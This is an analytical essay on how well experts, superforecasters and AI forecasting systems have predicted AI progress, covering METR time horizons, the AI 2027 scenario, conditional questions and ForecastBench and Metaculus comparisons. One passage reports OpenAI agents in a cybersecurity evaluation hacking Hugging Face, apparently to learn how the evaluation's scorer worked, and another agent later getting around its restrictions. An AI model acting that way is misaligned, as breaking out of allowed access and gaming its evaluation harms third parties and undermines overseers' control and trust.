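The programming result in the first row looks worse for the experts than it probably was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites it as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. But a reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the experts had in effect predicted two correct answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave five. Before the survey, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI systems could already do. Todd gives a score of 53 percent for the end of 2025, presumably on a different set of problems.

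METR's time horizon can be compared more closely with a trend. The question in the second row uses a stricter version, which requires 80 percent success instead of 50 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a starting value of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the survey opened. From that value, each forecast for 31 December implies a doubling time.

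| Forecast | Task length at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 255 days |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| Todd | 6 hours | 128 days |
| Fast trend since 2024 | 10.9 hours | 89 days |

The superforecasters' median was almost exactly on the long-run trend, and the experts' was close to it. Both groups may simply have guessed that the figure would slightly more than double. Either way, they expected progress to return to its old speed two years after it had sped up. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

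That comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because METR measured the two trends at 50 percent success, and growth at 80 percent could differ. Forecasters also could not have known that a large jump would arrive within three weeks. But they erred in the same direction as forecasters in the 2022 tournament, despite having three more years of evidence.

The panel has raised its forecasts of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Most panel members also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. Todd, who usually forecast faster progress than they did, says that he and they were right about this.

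### A scenario at two thirds of its pace

Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI take over all coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project's own review from early 2026, found that measurable progress in the first year had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress would take about a year and a half.

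The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, and weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The creators chose the lower figure because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies own. Choosing the figure less favorable to their scenario makes their self-grading more credible. Todd reports a later estimate of 70 to 90 percent. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

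The scenario's creators consider most of their qualitative predictions to be on track, although they predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead and it was at most two months ahead. The scenario's claims that matter most for the risk of catastrophe are about alignment, meaning whether AI systems share their developers' aims. A reader objected that these claims can't be graded in the same way, because nobody can confirm them until something goes wrong.

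Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's creators, had the same year of graded results but still disagreed about future progress. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected the step from there to superintelligence to take about one year, and Lifland expected about two. They wrote that even at the end of 2026, probably no one would be able to be highly confident about whether that takeoff would begin in 2027.

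### Which trend held

The trend that held was mainly in benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, models succeeded 80 percent of the time on real work tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. At Google, the equivalent task length was about nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

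METR had expected a gap, because it times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the extrapolations are three or four times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, someone who forecast slow progress in 2025 may have been wrong about the benchmarks but closer to right about usefulness. Customers paid far more for these systems than even enthusiasts had expected, however, which is evidence against this.

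Forecasters who expected the benchmark trend to continue still deserve credit. Many informed people thought it would slow, and the LEAP medians leaned towards the older, slower trend. Seeing that the causes of progress were still operating took some judgment. Todd had argued in March 2025 that four of them, including larger training runs and giving models longer to think, would continue through 2028, and so far they have.

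As long as the trend holds, someone who expected it to continue in 2026 because she had studied what drives it will earn the same accuracy score as someone who expected it to continue because he always extends trends.

### Four kinds of break

AI progress sped up in 2024 and may have sped up again inside Anthropic. According to Naam, METR estimated that the company's internal measure of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it, so AI's own contribution remains uncertain.

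The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the successor to the AI Digest survey. The new survey asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizon in 2026, and a play-money market on Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copied the question. In March 2026, traders there gave an 18 percent chance to less than three months, about 52 percent to between three and four and a half months, and 5 percent to more than seven months. A result below three months would be some evidence for the view that AI will speed up its own development, although people who simply extended the 89-day trend would also have predicted it.

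"Uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, might be a better early signal. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo puts it at about 2 and expects the part above 1 to double every five months, which would bring uplift to 9 after 15 months. He treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's findings, as roughly a lower bound. The same growth from 1.04 would give only 1.32. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. People who agree on every benchmark score can therefore disagree widely about uplift, and better measurements of it would show whose view is right before the benchmarks did.

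A single benchmark can also jump while the overall trend stays smooth. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, the best score rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 30 percent in July and 63 percent in September on the organisers' standard set-up. Epoch's combined index rose at close to its usual rate over roughly the same period.

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 looks less abrupt in terms of odds. The odds of success rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 and then to 1.7, roughly tripling every month in both intervals. Todd says he had underrated the importance of small gains at the bottom of such scales. Three points fitted after the fact are too few to establish a law, and nobody could have known the rate in March. Still, a forecaster who expected the score to follow an S-curve would have been less surprised than one who extrapolated it in percentage points.

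A rough base rate for large jumps in technology comes from AI Impacts, which searched nearly forty historical trends. It found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons. That is about one such event per thousand years of each trend. The rate for an ordinary trend is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps. The rate is also hard to apply to AI, where a benchmark may last only two or three years before models reach the maximum score. It is a good reason to doubt that any particular measure will leap by a century's worth of progress next year, but it is little help in estimating the chance of smaller jumps that would still surprise forecasters.

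Mathematics may provide an example. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. Todd himself gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, but mathematicians have not yet fully verified the solution. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who had predicted such progress. This one success does not show that Schmidt is an accurate forecaster, just as single correct calls did not show this for the economists Denrell and Fang studied.

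The LEAP forecasts imply that progress will slow. The median expert expected a task length of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave an even chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. If that means the end of 2030, the doubling time would rise from about seven months to more than three years. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a milder slowdown, to about 20 months per doubling. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, so few panel members may have intended such a sharp break. *AI 2027* also forecasts slower growth in computing power and research staff, but it assumes that AI's contribution to research will make up for some of it.

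A new kind of event may not appear on any existing chart. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and announced a wider pause in September after another agent got around its restrictions.

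Weeks before the attack, LEAP had asked about harm from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 percent chance, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it ever happened, would happen by 2031. They also gave an even chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

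The attack on Hugging Face was a serious warning, but nobody reported deaths or damage on that scale, and the pauses were OpenAI's own decisions. A forecaster who had expected agents to escape from an evaluation would have gained nothing on either question. The question about releases had already come close to a yes on 12 June, when the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because the models were already public. A forecaster can foresee a new kind of danger and still get no credit because the question writer pictured it differently.

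### Questions that depend on a warning sign

Forecasters who agree about next year may disagree sharply about what would follow a particular event. In a conditional question, they estimate the probability of an outcome if a named event happens, and organisers score the estimates only if it does. The estimates can therefore reveal disagreements about a break in the trend while the trend still holds.

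Suppose Nina and Omar both expect AI progress to stay on trend. On ordinary questions about the next few months, Nina typically says 52 percent and Omar 48. But if an AI company showed that its models were doing most of its research, Nina would give a 60 percent chance that the pace of progress would double within a year, and Omar 10 percent. If the company did show this, a doubling within the year would favour Nina by 6 to 1, and no doubling would favour Omar by 2.25 to 1.

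If Nina's probabilities are right, it would take about 940 independent ordinary questions to reach 20-to-1 evidence in her favour. It would take about 40 conditional questions if each one's warning sign had a 10 percent chance of appearing, and only about four of those would count. Nobody could write 40 independent warning signs about AI, because many would appear together or not at all. Even so, forecasters could learn more from a few good conditional questions than from years of benchmark forecasts.

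McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find such questions. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the risk. The researchers ranked the questions by combining likelihood and size of change, because a question is of little use if the event would greatly change a forecaster's estimate but almost certainly won't happen.

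By this measure, the new questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. One of the best asked whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5 percent of voters from taking part in a national election. A popular question about when machines would match human intelligence scored far lower. But the ratings come from eight people who were judging very small probabilities quickly. Superforecasters mostly valued questions about concrete harm, while the worried experts also wanted to know about advanced capabilities and whether developers had aligned the systems. Questions chosen by one group could leave out the evidence that would persuade the other.

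Other projects have begun to ask what a faster trend would lead to. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters considered how the world would change if AI sped up its own development. LEAP asked for forecasts under slow and rapid progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. The median expert also forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 would be $35 billion under slow progress and $50 billion under rapid progress. The cybercrime forecast is the more useful test because it will resolve soon and does not require a disaster to do so.

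Conditional forecasts have a known weakness as a guide to policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a decision-maker usually wants to know what an event would cause, while the forecast may only reflect what tends to accompany it. For example, heavy investment might lead to both rapid AI progress and high cybercrime losses. This matters less for comparing forecasters, because they can be right or wrong about which events go together whatever the cause. AI systems have so far done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

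The attack on Hugging Face may be an early test of one of McCaslin's warning signs, which is that by 2050 developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI that has sought power, for instance by hacking or infiltrating key systems. The agents did hack another company, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and it is not clear how much containing them cost. If the attack counts, the researchers can check whether it has changed the minds of the people who said in advance how much such an event would.

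## AI forecasting systems and the questions behind their records, 2025 to 2026

A typical AI forecasting system runs a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that searches the news, splits a question into smaller ones, and combines several forecasts into one. In 2024 these systems were clearly worse than superforecasters, but by the summer of 2026 the best had roughly caught up on ordinary questions.

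### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems a new set of questions every two weeks and scores their forecasts as the answers come in. Karger et al., in *ForecastBench*, first compared models with people on 200 questions, and expert forecasters beat the best model by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

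"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute's test assumes that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. That probability was 41 percent for Cassi, 15 and 16 percent for two xAI systems, and 14 percent for one from Google DeepMind. These figures are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest lead for the superforecasters either.

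The comparison is also indirect, because thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024 and Cassi's system answered different ones two years later. The institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score on the same questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports a score of 0.083 for the superforecasters on 57 market questions and 0.100 for the market, an advantage of 0.017. Cassi's advantage on its own questions was 0.022, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. Its lead of 0.005 over the superforecasters is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty in its advantage over the market.

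ForecastBench reports accuracy on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50 percent. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although both scores were based on the same two-year-old forecasts. The scale depends on the average difficulty of all the benchmark's market questions, which had risen by 37 percent.

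### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome a probability 18 percent lower than the Pros did, for example 49 percent instead of 60.

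| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) analysed the spring comparison, which covered 99 questions, for Metaculus in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The Pros won again, but the interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero, so the lead could easily be luck. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. Only four of the ten did so in the newest results, which Wilson (2026) published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Pros have now led in all six seasons, but their last two leads are too small to be strong evidence that they forecast better than the bots.

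On 5 September 2026 a bot won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had noted that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning that season.

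A cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck strongly affects who wins. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in spring were in the top ten partway through the summer. A bot from the startup Preseen was 40th at that stage, although the company had come third in spring. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The Pros' six seasons are better evidence, and they also point to near-parity.

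### Where the questions come from

ForecastBench draws 500 questions for each round. Software generates half of them, the "dataset questions", by filling in templates with data from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The other half, the "market questions", come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A conference presentation, *ForecastBench* (2025), lists eight horizons for a standard dataset question, from seven days to ten years. Forecasters give only one forecast for a standard market question, which is for its final outcome.

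Most long-horizon forecasts have not yet resolved for any forecaster. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts will resolve in July 2027 and their ten-year forecasts in 2034. New systems have much shorter records, because the Forecasting Research Institute adds a system to its main ranking after only 50 days, according to its *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Cassi's entry is dated 10 May 2026. If it made its first forecasts that day, only 67 days had passed when the institute announced parity. In that case, its dataset forecasts could have resolved only at 7 and 30 days, and its market forecasts only if the questions settled within about two months.

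No one seems to have counted how many questions concern rare events or breaks in a series. The closest figure is Dominus's finding that half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100. Many of these prices were probably that extreme because little time was left, as in IARPA's tournament. If the prices were accurate and averaged 2 points from certainty, two or three of these questions in each round would resolve against the price, and they could be on any subject from football to coups.

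Dataset questions will sometimes cover a sudden break, since a series can crash while forecasts are open. But whether a share price will be higher in a month is a yes-or-no question, and Taleb objected that such answers omit the size of any crash.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, made similar objections in April. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that clients mostly need distributions over several outcomes or a range of values, and that the resolved questions lean towards short horizons and regular data, where AI has an advantage. In July, its *Not So Fast* added that even some market questions favour AI in this way, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company also complains that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts.

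Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection about horizons is correct. Its objection about teamwork is also plausible, given the Good Judgment Project's experiments, though it concerns how well people can forecast rather than how AI handles breaks. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, where it said the Pros had led "by a large margin", but the spring comparison weakened that argument when it came out six weeks later.

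Superforecasters had raised some of these doubts before AI systems caught up. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median forecast in a survey published in February 2026 was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, but many said this would not mean much. One superforecaster pointed out that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance.

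The institute responds that Cassi's result on market questions is significant because these questions often require judgment about new, one-off events. It also published most of the caveats itself. It promised a new round for autumn 2026 with superforecasters, new dataset questions, and quantile questions, which ask for the value that a quantity has a given chance of staying below. These changes would replace the outdated human baseline and end the restriction to yes-or-no questions. No results from the new round or the quantile questions seem to have appeared by early December.

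### The price in the prompt

Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price of each market question as it stood ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can get a respectable score by repeating that price. The institute that runs the benchmark found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

Dominus tested whether any forecaster does better than the market. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus treats both as special cases because other people had singled them out beforehand, which would make those p-values more impressive. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were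 the human benchmark from the start, but it is weak for Cassi, which the institute singled out for topping the ranking, based on many of the same answers.

The test is also slightly harsher than Dominus describes. He writes that the 442 lost to the price they were shown, but the benchmark compares them with the price on the day the forecast was due, which reflects ten more days of news. A forecaster who copied the older price would have a Brier score about 0.008 worse than the newer price. Most entries still did poorly, since 75 percent of those on the published ranking score no better than that forecaster would.

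The institute's own test models scored 51.5 on the 100-point scale without the market price, barely above the score for always answering 50 percent, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models had no access to the news, so the best systems would surely score higher than 51.5 without the price. How much higher is unknown, because outside entrants don't take the test both with and without the price.

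The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right comparison for systems that have search tools. It scores forecasters against the market because they should rank above the market only if they outperform it. The superforecasters saw the price too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36 percent seemed about right. Giving both sides the price is fair, but it makes parity easier to reach, because two forecasters who stay close to the same price will get similar scores however different their own judgment is.

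### When the market is wrong

A forecasting system should usually stay near the market price. Suppose its own estimates are typically off by 15 percentage points and the market's by 5, and the errors are unrelated. The most accurate average of the two gives each a weight inversely proportional to its squared error, which is 10 percent for the system's estimate and 90 percent for the price.

Suppose something changes and the market is slow to react. The market price implies a 5 percent chance, the true chance is 30 percent, and the system's own estimate is exactly right. With its usual weights, the system will report 7.5 percent, which retains nine tenths of the market's error. Its expected Brier score is still 0.012 better than the market's, which would count as a good result on ForecastBench, not far short of the superforecasters' advantage of 0.017. But a person who needed to know about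 the danger would learn almost nothing from a forecast of 7.5 percent.

Such a system catches up once the price moves, so it is no later than the market. But the market can be late, as it was with COVID-19 in February 2020.

The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, going back to November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the system did as well as the market but no better and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100 percent chance, while the market put it in the low 90s and the AI below 90. Good Judgment also says that when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply towards no further rate rises, while its forecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

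A company picked these few successes from its own record. They show how anchoring on the price could lead to errors, but not how often superforecasters are right when they disagree with the price. A forecast of 100 percent gains less than 0.01 over one in the low 90s if the event happens, and carries an infinite log penalty if it doesn't.

Some AI systems do find mistakes in market prices. FutureSearch, which bets where its AI thinks the market is wrong, gained 6 percent on $100,000 between June and September on Kalshi, a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Taleb and his co-authors had asked why superforecasters weren't rich, and at least one AI developer has since become rich. But Kalshi's contracts pay fixed sums, so these gains still reflect skill at binary questions. An AI that scans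 hundreds of small markets for careless pricing may not be especially good at noticing a mistake that nearly everyone is making.

### Ranges and very small probabilities

In Metaculus's spring comparison, 27 of the 99 questions were about numbers, such as the average price of petrol in April, and forecasters had to say how likely each range of values was. The bots beat the Pros on these questions by 3.5 points, after trailing by 23 a year earlier. The sample is small, but it contains no evidence that AI systems are worse at ranges than at yes-or-no questions.

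Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range the question allows, so bots are not penalized for their worst ones. Many developers also stop their bots from giving extreme probabilities. In autumn 2025, 38 percent of prize winners did so, and among the winners this was associated with better scores.

The scoring gives bots a reason to avoid very low forecasts. A bot that lowers its forecast from 2 percent to 0.01 percent gains 2 points if the event does not happen and loses 530 if it does, so one misread question can wipe out hundreds of small gains. But if a bot never goes below 2 percent, its record can't show whether it can tell a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 100,000 one.

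Metaculus instructs its own bots to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good advice for winning, since two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring resolved "no". But it also explicitly tells the bots to adopt a habit that Sempere worried human forecasters would pick up from short-range questions without noticing.

In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) criticise existing benchmarks for covering few types of question and for not testing confidence thoroughly. Their benchmark also includes questions about time frames, which are useful for turning points because a forecaster can be right that a change is coming and badly wrong about when.

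Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two systems how likely the US and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system estimated 1 percent and Preseen's 2.2 percent. The second estimate is more than double the first, but the difference would hardly affect a Brier score. Systems that use similar models and the same news may also make the same mistakes, so even exact agreement between them would be less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts. Alexander disregarded both answers because he thought the question was outside what the systems are good at. He admitted that this was the first time their answers had really challenged his views.

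### Advising a government on a sudden jump

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to prepare for a sudden jump in AI capability. For two years the system has answered monthly questions about benchmark scores, new models and company revenue, and its record is excellent. Every month it has also given a 1 percent chance that AI would make a normal year's progress within the month, and such a jump has never happened.

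The record supports using the system to forecast next month's benchmark scores and to inform decisions that depend on them, such as which models to test first. If its forecasts often departed from the trend line and were right, that would also be evidence that they account for what drives progress.

It gives very little support for the 1 percent. If preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of damage, it is worth doing when the chance of a jump in the coming year is above 20 percent.

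| True chance of a jump each month | Chance of a jump within a year | Chance of two years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 79% |
| 3% | 31% | 48% |

The government should prepare only if the second row is true. Two quiet years favour the first row by only 1.6 to 1, which is too weak to decide whether to prepare. A smaller programme that costs $200 million and prevents the same damage would be worth its price at any chance above 4 percent. The government could start that programme whichever row is true.

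A system's record on monthly questions is even less informative about its ability to give longer warnings. If preparations take six months, a forecast that predicts a jump only one month ahead comes too late, and the system's monthly scores would not reveal this or show how large a jump to prepare for.

Good forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Some experts treat the misses since 2022 as one correlated error that need not recur. Others suspect that starting from base rates works worse for AI than for other subjects. The government cannot correct for this by telling the system to assume fast progress. According to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute,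 the system would raise its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

A further test, easy to run, would be to record the system's forecasts before it sees any market price, then examine the questions where forecast and price differ by, say, 20 points. Choosing cases by the forecast rather than by the outcome avoids the forecaster's dilemma. The results would show whether the system's forecasts are worth using when they differ sharply from the market's.

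The government could also test models on past turning points, such as the early weeks of COVID-19 or the acceleration of AI progress in 2024. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably keep them from influencing its forecasts, so each test would need a model whose training data ended before the turning point. There are also few past turning points to use.

Simulated worlds avoid both problems. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can load the same saved position many times and see the range of outcomes. The institute is testing forecasts of what would happen if one thing changed, but the same method would work for rare events. If the adviser gave some disaster in the game a 1 percent chance, a thousand replays should produce about ten disasters, and thirty would show that its estimate was far too low. Researchers could also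 change the rules partway through and see how soon its forecasts adjusted. Failing such a test would be a good reason to distrust the adviser's 1 percent estimates. Passing would be encouraging, though AI progress may change course in ways that no game includes.
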